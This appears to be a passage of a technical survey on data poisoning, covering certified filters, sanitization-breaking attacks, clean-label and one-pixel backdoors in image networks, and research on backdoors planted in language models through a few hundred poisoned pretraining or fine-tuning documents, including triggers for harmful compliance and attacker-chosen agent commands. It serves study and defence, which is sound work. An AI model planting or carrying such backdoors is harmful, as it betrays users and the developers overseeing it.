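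A defense that stops known attacks may still fail against a new one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) estimated the most damage that any attack could do for a given dataset and filter. They studied two filters that use the centroid, or average position, of each class. The sphere filter discards examples that lie too far from the centroid of their labelled class. The slab filter does the same but measures distance only along the line that joins the two centroids.

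In the one-dimensional example, the negative centroid is −2. A sphere filter that allows a distance of 2 would discard the planted examples at 0.8 and 10. The attacker could still plant a negative example at 0, but this would move the hard-margin threshold only to 0.5.

If the attacker adds ε planted examples for every clean one, the bound is

worst test loss ≲ minimum over θ of [ average clean training loss + ε · largest loss on any permitted example ]

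The argument has three steps. First, if the clean training set is large and the model does not overfit, the test loss is close to the training loss on clean data. Second, the hinge loss is never negative, so adding the planted examples cannot lower the total loss. Third, the attacker maximizes a fixed model's loss by putting every planted example at the permitted point where the loss is highest. Steinhardt and colleagues compute the bound by repeatedly finding that point and adjusting the model to it. These points form an actual attack, and for convex losses such as the hinge loss, the training loss it causes approaches the bound as the number of points grows.

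The guarantee is approximate because it assumes that training and test losses are close and that the filter keeps important clean examples. Computing it also requires clean data, so a developer can use it to compare filters in advance but not to certify a model trained on data of unknown quality.

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filters an unrealistic advantage by basing them on the true centroids. They tested two image datasets. One had 13,007 MNIST images of 1s and 7s, and the other, Dogfish, had 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 values from a pretrained neural network. Even with 30% added poison, no attack they tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%. But on IMDB, a collection of 25,000 reviews labelled positive or negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 different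 words, most of them irrelevant to the label, so an attacker has many ways to alter an example without moving it suspiciously far from its centroid.

A real defender has to calculate the centroids from data that may already contain poison. In the one-dimensional example, the planted 0.8 moves the negative centroid from −2 to −1.3. On the image datasets, using poisoned centroids made little difference at up to 5% poison, and Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify them. At 30% poison, the error reached 40% on the MNIST digits and 22% on Dogfish. The attack placed nearly all its examples at one spot, which shifted a centroid and rotated the slab until that spot counted as normal.

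### Attacks that get past the filters

The same three researchers then studied attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). They tested five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. Two were versions of the sphere and slab filters. The others removed examples far from their nearest neighbours, examples that a first model fitted badly, and examples that did not follow the main patterns of variation in the data. These filters stopped every existing attack they tried.

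Koh and colleagues' new attacks cluster the planted examples together. A filter based on nearest neighbours cannot flag an example that has five near-copies beside it, and a model is more likely to fit a group than a lone outlier. They proved that clustering does not weaken the attack on a two-class SVM if the set of permitted examples in each class is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members. Under the hinge loss, a group of planted examples in one class that all violate the margin has exactly the same effect on the model as the same number of copies of their average. The attacker therefore needs only two distinct examples, one per class, and can add a little noise to the copies so that the defender cannot remove them by deleting duplicates.

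Clustering the poisoned examples does not get them past the sphere and slab filters, because 3% poison hardly moves a centroid, so the attacker searches only among examples that these filters allow. One of the attacks is a faster alternative to the gradient-following method from 2012. It first chooses "decoy" parameters, those of a bad model that still fits the clean training data fairly well, and then looks for poisoned examples that make ordinary training produce those parameters. On the Enron spam dataset, with 4,137 training emails, this attack took 27 seconds to reach 17% error, compared with 286 minutes for an improved version of the gradient attack.

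With 3% poisoned data, the strongest attack raised the error on Enron from 3% to 24% and on IMDB from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five filters the defender used. Error on Dogfish rose from 1% to 8% under the gradient attack, and error on the MNIST digits hardly changed. Flipping labels without changing the inputs was much less effective, so an attacker who faces filters like these apparently needs to control the inputs too.

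With the sphere filter in place, the error under attack generally rose when Koh and colleagues increased regularisation, which penalises large weights. This is surprising because regularisation limits the influence of any single example. Their explanation is that a more constrained model cannot fit both the few planted examples and the clean ones, so it fits the clean ones less well.

These attackers had the advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. When the defender used a different loss function or stopped training early, the filter that removes badly fitted examples again blocked much of the damage. The planted emails were only lists of word counts, which need not correspond to any readable message. The experiments show that automatic filters can fail, but a person reading the emails might have noticed something odd.

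Most of this evidence on security data comes from spam. The 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues also includes a test on malicious PDF files, but that test used an evasion attack rather than poisoning. Adding five to ten keywords to a file was almost always enough to get it past a linear SVM.

### Attacks on one group

Targeted poisoning can also aim at a whole group of inputs, such as a malware family that an attacker wants classified as harmless. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an online article with experiments on linear SVMs, credits Jagielski and colleagues with introducing these "subpopulation" attacks.

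The attacker in the article first builds a target model that misclassifies the whole group but does as little harm as possible elsewhere. The attacker then adds planted examples one at a time, choosing each to bring the trained SVM closer to the target model, until the SVM misclassifies at least half of the group. The number of planted examples divided by the number of clean ones measures how difficult the attack was.

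On artificial data with two values per input, nearly every group was easy to attack if the classes overlapped or many labels were random. In such data, many different boundaries fit the clean examples about equally well. When the classes were well separated, groups at the edge of a cluster could be attacked with few planted examples, but one in the middle required more than 800, because the boundary could not reach it without misclassifying many of its neighbours.

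The experimenters also trained SVMs on Adult, a dataset based on the US census, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They defined 4,338 groups of lower earners by attributes such as education and occupation. The SVM trained on clean data already misclassified enough members of 1,602 groups to meet the attacker's goal, which left 2,736 groups to attack. The experimenters needed 1,490 planted examples to make the SVM misclassify half of the lower earners who had never married, but 281 to do the same for divorced lower earners in craft and repair jobs.

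The best predictor of difficulty was how much worse the target model fitted the clean data than the original model did. Group size had no clear effect. In some comparisons, groups were easier to attack when more people with the same attributes earned over $50,000, since those people's labels already pulled the boundary in the attacker's direction. But this pattern was not reliable. Two groups of similar size that differed only in relationship status needed very different amounts of poison, and the article does not fully explain why.

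The article tests no filter against these attacks, but its results suggest that developers could protect a group at risk by collecting more correctly labelled examples that resemble it. A developer who checks only overall accuracy could easily miss the damage, because each group in the closest comparisons made up only 1% to 2% of the training set.

### Which datasets resist poisoning

Dogfish and the MNIST digits resisted poisoning well in these experiments, but the text datasets did not. This could mean some data is inherently harder to poison, or only that nobody has found an effective attack on it yet. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, tried to settle this by working out the best possible attack in a case simple enough to solve.

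Each input in their model is a single number, and the two classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread. The attacker may plant examples anywhere between −u and u. The classifier can choose its threshold and which side of it to call positive, but not the steepness of its score. Suya and colleagues prove that the best attack uses at most two positions, the extreme ends of the permitted range, with the wrong label at each. It either shifts the threshold or, if it is strong enough, reverses the classifier completely. When the class averages lie at equal distances on either side of zero, their condition for a reversal simplifies to

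ε(1 + u) ≥ (clean loss of the reversed classifier) − (clean loss of the correct one)

Suppose the standard deviation is 1 and the attacker adds 3% poison. If the class averages are −1 and 1, the attacker can reverse the classifier once u reaches about 53. If the averages are −2 and 2, u has to reach about 96, because a reversed classifier fits well-separated classes much worse. Reversing the classifier in this second case would raise its error from 2.3% to 97.7%.

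For linear classifiers with any number of inputs, Suya and colleagues could prove only an upper limit on the damage. With the hinge loss, the error after the best attack is at most

(clean loss) + ε · (1 + size)

where "size" is how far the permitted planted examples can vary in the direction that the clean model uses to separate the classes. This suggests that a dataset resists poisoning if its classes are far apart compared with both their own spread and the attacker's room to move.

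They compared these two ratios with the damage from the best of several attacks on undefended SVMs, using 3% poison:

| Dataset | Error before attack | Increase in error (points) | Class separation ÷ spread | Class separation ÷ attacker's room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
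| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The attacker's room on Enron was about a hundred times the distance between the classes, compared with about four times for 6s and 9s. Clean accuracy was a poor predictor of vulnerability to poisoning. Removing the 3% of emails nearest the boundary reduced Enron's initial error to 0.2% but left the dataset just as easy to poison. Adult had by far the highest initial error and was among the hardest to poison overall, although some groups within it take far less poison to attack than others.

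In the 2012 test, one planted image raised the error of an SVM trained on 100 digits to at least 15%. In the later test on 1s and 7s, 3% poison added only 2.4 points without any filter. Suya and colleagues criticise earlier tests for using heavily reduced training sets like the 2012 one. With 784 pixels and only 100 images, clean examples barely constrain many directions in the data, which probably explains much of the damage in 2012.

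The table shows a correlation, and seven datasets are too few to establish a general law. For Adult, the ratios tracked the increase in error only when Suya and colleagues calculated them on test examples that the clean model had classified correctly. There is some evidence that the relationship is causal, since gradually changing one factor in the MNIST digits also changed the damage gradually.

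The same factors help explain why filters work. When Suya and colleagues applied sphere and slab filters to Enron, class separation relative to the space where the attacker could place poisoning points rose from 0.01 to 0.11, and the error after the attack fell from 34.8% to 28.8%. The filters shrank that space, but the classes still overlapped as much as before, and most of the damage remained.

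Suya and colleagues also discuss the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which concerns attacks on a single chosen input. According to the conjecture, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to N/n, where n is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner would need to classify that input correctly. Rare or difficult inputs have a large n, so they would be the easiest to attack. The conjecture covers any learning algorithm, including neural networks, but n is usually unknown.

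## Poisoning neural networks with crafted training examples

The 2012 attack relied on the fact that an SVM's solution usually changes smoothly when one training example changes. This is because SVM training minimises a convex function, which has no separate local minima.

A neural network's loss has many minima, and the random starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one training approaches. Developers also tend to stop training before it reaches a minimum, so the equations that hold exactly for a trained SVM hold only approximately for a network. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that solving those equations takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters and memory proportional to its square. For a modest MNIST network with 450,000 parameters, the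 matrix in those equations would have about 200 billion entries.

### A problem in two levels

The attacker's task is the same for any model that learns from data:

maximise over x_c the validation loss L_val(ŵ), where ŵ minimises the training loss on the clean data plus x_c

The developer solves the inner problem by training the model, and the attacker solves the outer one by choosing the planted example x_c. This reverses the order of adversarial training. Here the model is trained in response to the attack, so testing each candidate x_c takes a complete training run. To target one particular input, the attacker replaces the validation loss with a measure of how far the model is from giving the desired wrong answer on that input. This formulation is still standard. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), a survey of attacks on overall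 accuracy, uses it to define clean-label attacks.

If x_c affects the validation loss only through the trained parameters, its gradient is

∇L_val = (∂ŵ/∂x_c)ᵀ · ∇_w L_val

The second factor is easy to compute because it is the same kind of gradient that ordinary training uses. The first, which describes how the trained parameters would change if x_c changed, is hard to compute. Attacks on neural networks either estimate it or work without it.

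### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated it with a tool that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s to measure how much a single observation affects a fitted model. If a training example z gets a little extra weight ε in the average loss, the trained parameters θ̂ shift by about

−ε · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained parameters. Removing z from a set of n examples corresponds to setting ε = −1/n, so the formula predicts the effect of removal without retraining.

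A model with a single parameter θ shows how accurate the prediction is. Minimising the average of ½(x − θ)² over the observations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 sets θ to their mean, 4. H is 1 here, and the formula predicts that removing the 10 will lower the mean by 6/5, to 2.8, while the true mean of the other four is 2.5. The error shrinks as the dataset grows, because each example then has less weight.

Multiplying the shift in the parameters by the gradient of the loss on a test picture gives the change in that loss. Training examples have more influence if the model fits them badly or if they push the parameters in a direction in which the rest of the data varies little.

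The formula assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and completed training. Koh and Liang added a correction to H and tested the formula on a convolutional network that met neither condition. The predicted and actual effects of removing the 100 most influential examples had a correlation of 0.86, but the network had only 2,616 parameters. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, note that influence functions are brittle on deep networks, whose loss surfaces are very irregular.

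Koh and Liang turned the tool into an attack by calculating how each pixel of a training image affects the loss on a chosen test image. They moved the pixels a small step in the direction that increased this loss, retrained the model, and repeated the process 100 times. They tested the attack on Dogfish, the photographs of dogs and fish, using Inception v3, a network already trained on ImageNet. They retrained only its last layer, which amounts to fitting a linear classifier to fixed features. This made the problem convex again, so the experiment avoids non-convexity, the main difficulty of neural networks.

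The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly before the attack. Koh and Liang then attacked each of those 591 images separately. Altering one training image caused the model to misclassify the target in 57% of cases. Altering two raised this to 77%, and altering ten worked for all but one test image. In the experiments with SVMs, 3% poisoned data raised the overall error on Dogfish by only about eight points. Evidently, a dataset can protect overall accuracy fairly well and still leave individual images vulnerable.

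Koh and Liang required each altered image to have the same 8-bit representation as the original, so the two looked the same. Taken literally, this means that saving the altered image in an ordinary file format would erase the attack, so the result is better evidence of how sensitive training is than of a practical threat.

The most useful images to alter were ambiguous or mislabelled ones, which have a lot of influence because the model fits them badly. Altering a single photograph that contained both a dog and a fish flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 pictures of Koh's own dog. Ordinary flaws in training data can therefore make a deliberate attack easier.

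### Differentiating through training

Muñoz-González and colleagues dropped the assumption that training reaches a minimum. They treated training as a fixed number of small updates, which it is in practice, and calculated how the crafted example x_c affects the result of those updates.

Suppose a model has one parameter w, the training loss is ½(w − x_c)², and training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1. If training ran to completion, w would equal x_c, so moving x_c by 1 would move w by 1. After ten updates, however, w is only 0.65 · x_c, so moving x_c by 1 moves w by 0.65. A method that assumes completed training would overestimate this effect as 1.

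The calculation runs from the last update to the first. It starts with dx = 0 and with dw equal to the gradient of the validation loss, and at each step it applies

dx ← dx − η · dw · ∇ₓ∇_w L

dw ← dw − η · dw · ∇_w∇_w L

where η is the step size and L the training loss. At the end, dx is the gradient that the attacker needs. Both lines use the parameters as they were at that point in training, and storing every intermediate version of a large network would take too much memory. The "back-gradient" method reconstructs them instead, by running the updates in reverse.

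Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the attack on 4,601 emails, each described by the presence or absence of 54 words, and on 1,079 programs, about half of them ransomware. Each training set had 100 examples, and each planted example started as a mislabeled copy of a training example. On the emails, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and that of a neural network with ten hidden units to 25%. On the ransomware data, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

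Their results on MNIST digits are less alarming than the paper's title suggests. The attack almost doubled the error with poison making up under 6% of the training data, but the model was logistic regression, a linear classifier. When the aim was to make the same kind of model read 8s as 3s, under 4% poison raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%. For the deep network with 450,000 parameters, they added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 images of 1s, 5s and 6s, and the error hardly rose. In the same set-up, the attack raised logistic regression's error from 2% to 4.3%, while random wrong labels raised it to only 2.1%.

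Planted examples made for logistic regression had no effect on the deep network. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks may be more resistant, at least to very small amounts of poison. They did not test larger amounts on the deep network, probably because each planted example requires many training runs.

### Feature collision

An attacker who wants only one particular input misclassified can avoid most of this computation. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that exploits transfer learning, a common shortcut in which a developer takes a network someone else has trained on a large dataset, keeps its early layers fixed, and trains only the last layer on a new task. The fixed layers turn each picture x into a list of numbers f(x), called its features, and the last layer is a linear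 classifier on those features.

The attacker chooses a target t, such as a photograph of a fish that the model should call a dog, and a base image b from the class "dog". The poisoned image p is the x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term moves p's features close to those of the fish, and the second keeps p looking like the base image, so an honest annotator will label it "dog". The constant β sets the balance between them. When the developer trains the last layer on p with its correct label, the boundary shifts to put p among the dogs, and the target usually ends up on the same side because its features are almost identical to p's. The attacker needs to know f but not the training data, and does not have to modify the target picture.

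Shafahi and colleagues attacked the same network and task as Koh and Liang. They added one poisoned image to 1,800 clean ones, repeated the experiment for 1,099 targets, and succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 points from 99.5%, so a developer would have no reason to suspect anything.

The attack's perfect success rate also reflects the small size of the training set. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poisoned one. With more clean images per weight, the model would have to balance fitting the poisoned image against fitting the others. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker cannot generally expect 100% success on transfer learning tasks.

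The attack is much harder when the developer trains all the layers. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a small version of AlexNet for CIFAR-10, and an attack with a single poisoned image failed. During training, the early layers changed until the poisoned frog's features were again close to those of other frogs, while the target aeroplane's features stayed close to those of other aeroplanes. The attack had relied on a flaw in the features, which training on the poisoned image corrected.

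To prevent this, they blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, at 30% opacity, and used 50 poisoned images made from different base images. About 60% of attacks then made the network classify a bird as a dog. Attacks meant to make it classify an aeroplane as a frog succeeded 53% of the time for randomly chosen aeroplanes, and 70% of the time for the 50 aeroplanes it had classified correctly but with the least confidence. Unusual pictures were easier to attack, as the Lethal Dose Conjecture would predict. Fifty images are only 0.1% of CIFAR-10, but the network started from weights already trained on clean data and trained for ten more passes, so these figures do not apply to a network trained from scratch.

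### Attacking an unknown network

Feature collision works poorly if the attacker does not know the network, because two images with nearly identical features in one network may have quite different features in another. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) introduced an attack that depends less on knowing the network. The attack, called convex polytope, uses several poisoned images, crafted so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs.

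Suppose two poisoned images have the features (0, 2) and (2, 0), and the target has (1, 1). Any linear classifier gives the target the average of the scores it gives the two poisoned images, so if both of those scores are positive, the target's score is too. Neither poisoned image has to be close to the target, so the attack can tolerate larger differences between networks.

Zhu and colleagues made each set of poisoned images with 18 surrogate models of six designs. They switched off random parts of the surrogates at each step, which has a similar effect to using many more surrogates. They then retrained the last layer of eight networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, five of which (1%) were poisoned ships, and checked whether the networks classified a chosen frog image as a ship. The attack's success rate was near or above 50% for most of the networks, including ones whose design was not among the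 surrogates. The success rate of feature collision never exceeded 50%.

The attack still worked on some networks when the surrogates and the target network shared no training images, though both sets came from CIFAR-10, so an attacker may need only similar data. Almost every attack failed when the developer retrained all the layers. Zhu and colleagues then surrounded the target with crafted examples in the features of several layers at once. This raised the success rate above 60% for networks that shared a design with a surrogate, but the attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, whose design was less like the surrogates'.

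The changes to these poisoned images were not especially subtle, with an L-infinity limit of 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255, three times the usual limit on CIFAR-10. All the tests used frogs as targets and ships as the poisoned class.

### One altered pixel

The simplest attack is a backdoor triggered by a single pixel, and it needs no gradients or knowledge of the model. In *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018) picked a random pixel position and set the blue value there to zero in every training picture of one class, such as aeroplanes. This changes one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture and leaves the labels correct, but the network can now recognise an aeroplane by that pixel alone. When the attacker later makes the same change to a picture of a frog, the network tends to misclassify it.

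Alberti and colleagues trained six networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number digits from Google Street View. The table shows how often each network misclassified test pictures from the second class.

| Network | CIFAR-10, trained on original data | CIFAR-10, trained on altered data | SVHN, trained on original data | SVHN, trained on altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 28.7% | 87.2% | 12.9% | 91.4% |
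| AlexNet | 11.1% | 83.7% | 5.5% | 97.0% |
| VGG-16 | 5.3% | 90.1% | 3.7% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-18, adapted to small pictures | 4.7% | 74.1% | 3.9% | 89.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.6% | 60.7% | 2.6% | 68.1% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 23.8% | 42.4% | 3.6% | 40.9% |

The rates for the first four networks range from 74.1% to 98.9%. The much deeper DenseNet-121 was less vulnerable, though its error on CIFAR-10 still rose more than twentyfold. The standard ResNet-18 was the least vulnerable, but probably not because its design is more robust. It takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so CIFAR-10 images have to be enlarged sevenfold in each direction, and the version adapted to small images was far more vulnerable. These figures count all wrong answers, including those the networks would have given without the attack, so they somewhat overstate the attack success rate.

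The attacker alters a whole class, which is a tenth of CIFAR-10, and also has to alter the validation pictures. The network comes to depend on the pixel so heavily that it often fails to recognise aeroplanes in pictures without it, which a developer with a clean test set would notice. Alberti and colleagues also list ways to weaken the attack. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, removes the trigger, and JPEG compression may do the same. Randomly shifting and flipping the training pictures should make the pixel a less consistent clue. In rough early tests on ImageNet, larger pictures seemed to need more altered pixels.

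The same mechanism can also work by accident. If the camera that took all the pictures of one class had a dead sensor pixel, a network could presumably learn the same shortcut, and an attacker who found out about it could use it.

### Adversarial examples as poison

Most of these attacks target one picture or one class. Fowl and colleagues instead tried to ruin a deep network's overall accuracy, and they replaced the two-level problem with a much easier one. They trained a network on clean data, kept its parameters fixed, and used 250 steps of projected gradient descent to turn every training picture into an adversarial example for that network. They then trained networks from scratch on the altered pictures with their correct labels.

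Fowl and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 training images with perturbations under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 94.56% to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Random noise with the same limit reduced accuracy only to 90.52%, and the best earlier attack they compared reduced it to 19.85%. The poisoned images also worked on four other architectures, with accuracies between 6% and 11%. On ImageNet, they pushed all the images of each class towards one wrong class, and accuracy fell from 66.56% to 1.45%.

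A network can learn to classify the poisoned pictures by their perturbations, because these stay the same throughout training. The ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the poisoned training pictures correctly, but only 6.16% of the same pictures without the perturbations. Adversarial training on similar pictures instead makes networks more robust, because it computes new perturbations against the current network at every step and the network cannot rely on them.

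Fowl and colleagues explain the damage as a hidden form of mislabelling. To make a network classify a picture of a dog as a cat, the attack adds faint patterns that networks associate with cats. A person still sees a dog and labels the picture "dog", so a new network trained on such pictures learns to associate cat patterns with the label "dog". It then classifies real cats as dogs.

Fowl and colleagues tested this by giving each poisoned picture the label that the original network assigned to it, so that the perturbed dog became a "cat", and training a new ResNet-18 on these seemingly wrong labels. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 75.69%, compared with 6.25% for a network trained with the labels a person would choose. The mistakes of the network trained with human labels also fitted the explanation, because when the attack had pushed dogs towards cats, it labelled clean cats as dogs. They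 also trained a network on SVHN digits labelled by the original network. It did much worse on CIFAR-10, so the labels alone cannot account for the recovery, and the poisoned pictures must contain real information about the classes.

A defender cannot easily use this trick, because relabelling requires the original network or the clean data used to train it. Adversarial training restored accuracy to 83.01%, while none of the other defences tested raised it above 25%.

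The attack also works only if almost the entire training set is poisoned. A network trained on only the clean tenth of CIFAR-10 reached 82.3% accuracy, and adding the poisoned remainder raised this slightly, to 85.3%. When half the pictures were clean, accuracy was 92.2% with the poisoned half and 92.5% without it. The poisoned pictures in a mixed dataset are therefore mostly useless rather than harmful. This makes the method less useful as an attack but suits Fowl and colleagues' purpose, which is to let a social media company publish its users' photographs in a form that others cannot use for training. Any developer with a clean test set would also easily notice these poisons, unlike those aimed only at robust accuracy.

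### The attacks under common conditions

In a survey of 28 organisations, companies feared data poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) cite this survey in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* and examine how much of that fear the experiments justify. They first reproduced four attacks (feature collision, convex polytope and two clean-label backdoors) under conditions close to those of the original papers, and the attacks succeeded 69% to 92% of the time. They then changed one condition at a time.

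Small changes in the test conditions made the attacks much less successful. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51%, and convex polytope's from 88% to 19%, when the developer trained with stochastic gradient descent, the most common method, and randomly flipped and cropped the pictures. Both attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time against networks of a different design from the attacker's. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the target picture was a mirror image of the one the attacker had planned for. This matters outside the laboratory because an attacker can rarely predict the exact photograph a camera will take.

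Some of the supposedly clean-label images were also visibly damaged, and one poisoned cat was unrecognisable. The tests of transfer learning used the same dataset for both stages of training, whereas developers usually move to new data.

Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore built a benchmark with a budget of 8/255, random choices of target and class, and usually 100 trials per test. In the transfer tests on CIFAR-10, they took the early layers from a network trained on CIFAR-100 and poisoned 25 of the 2,500 new training images. In the tests that trained a network from scratch, they poisoned 500 of 50,000 images. They repeated the tests on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and added two newer attacks: Bullseye Polytope, a variant of convex polytope, and Witches' Brew, which approximates the two-level problem by pointing the gradients of the poisoned images in the direction that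 would misclassify the target.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, transfer, known network | CIFAR-10, transfer, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, transfer, known network | TinyImageNet, transfer, unknown network | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
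| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

Most of the older attacks almost never succeed when the developer trains from scratch. A success rate of 1% or 2% is probably not much higher than a network's ordinary mistakes would produce. But when a developer builds on a publicly available network, the attacker knows its features exactly, and in that setting Bullseye Polytope succeeded in at least 85% of trials. Witches' Brew worked about a quarter of the time on CIFAR-10 even against networks trained from scratch, without changing any labels.

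The benchmark disadvantages some attacks by allowing only one surrogate model. Zhu and colleagues designed convex polytope to use many, so its 7% success rate against an unknown network probably understates what a well-prepared attacker could do. The TinyImageNet tests on networks trained from scratch had only 25 trials, so those figures are rough.

Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the total number of training images while keeping the poisoned share at 1%. Success rates changed a great deal, with no consistent trend across attacks, and the relative ranking of the feature collision and convex polytope attacks reversed. The percentage of poisoned data is therefore a poor measure of an attacker's effort unless the size of the dataset is also known. The same problem arises with poisoned text corpora.

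*HalluProbe* (2026), which studies backdoors in models that process both images and text, notes that clean-label backdoors, which keep the correct labels, are generally weaker than those with changed labels. It adds that they are harder to detect, because filters that look for inconsistent labels are less likely to catch them, and suggests monitoring the model's behavior in use instead of searching its training data. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests the cruder changed-label kind, using a white square of 3 by 3 pixels as the trigger. It poisons 5%, 10% or 20% of the data, at least five times the share in the CIFAR-10 benchmark.

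## Poisoned documents in the training data of language models

A language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer first pretrains it on a huge corpus, mostly collected from the web, and then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Almost anyone can publish text on the web, and a pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read in full.

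In the image experiments, the percentage of poisoned data meant little without the size of the dataset. The difference between the share and the number of poisoned documents matters more for language models because their corpora keep growing. Adding clean text makes poisoning harder if an attacker has to control a fixed share of the corpus, but it gives no protection if a fixed number of documents is enough. Early research usually measured attacks by share. For example, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, a 2024 study, gave the attacker control of 0.1% of the pretraining data.

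### A fixed number in a growing corpus

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on 72 models they trained from scratch. The work was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient ratio, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

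The harmless backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares that fixed amount with the number of tokens an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of each corpus.

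| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens would take about 6 million documents, and 250 documents would make up one token in 24 million. It is not known whether 250 would still be enough at that scale.

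Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, which could have cancelled out the effect of the extra clean text. But the attack also worked about equally well when Souly and colleagues changed the amount of clean text and kept the model size fixed. In another test, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

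Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples made the language-switching backdoor succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

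"Near-constant" therefore means that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly depends on the amount of clean data. It does depend on other things, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. When Souly and colleagues raised GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate sixteenfold, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20.

### Behaviours that need more poison

In its own summary, Anthropic limits the result to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours, and more complex behaviours seem to need more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that issue commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agents issue a command chosen by the attacker. With 250 poisoned documents, the agents never issued this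 command at any size tested, although each of these tests was a single training run.

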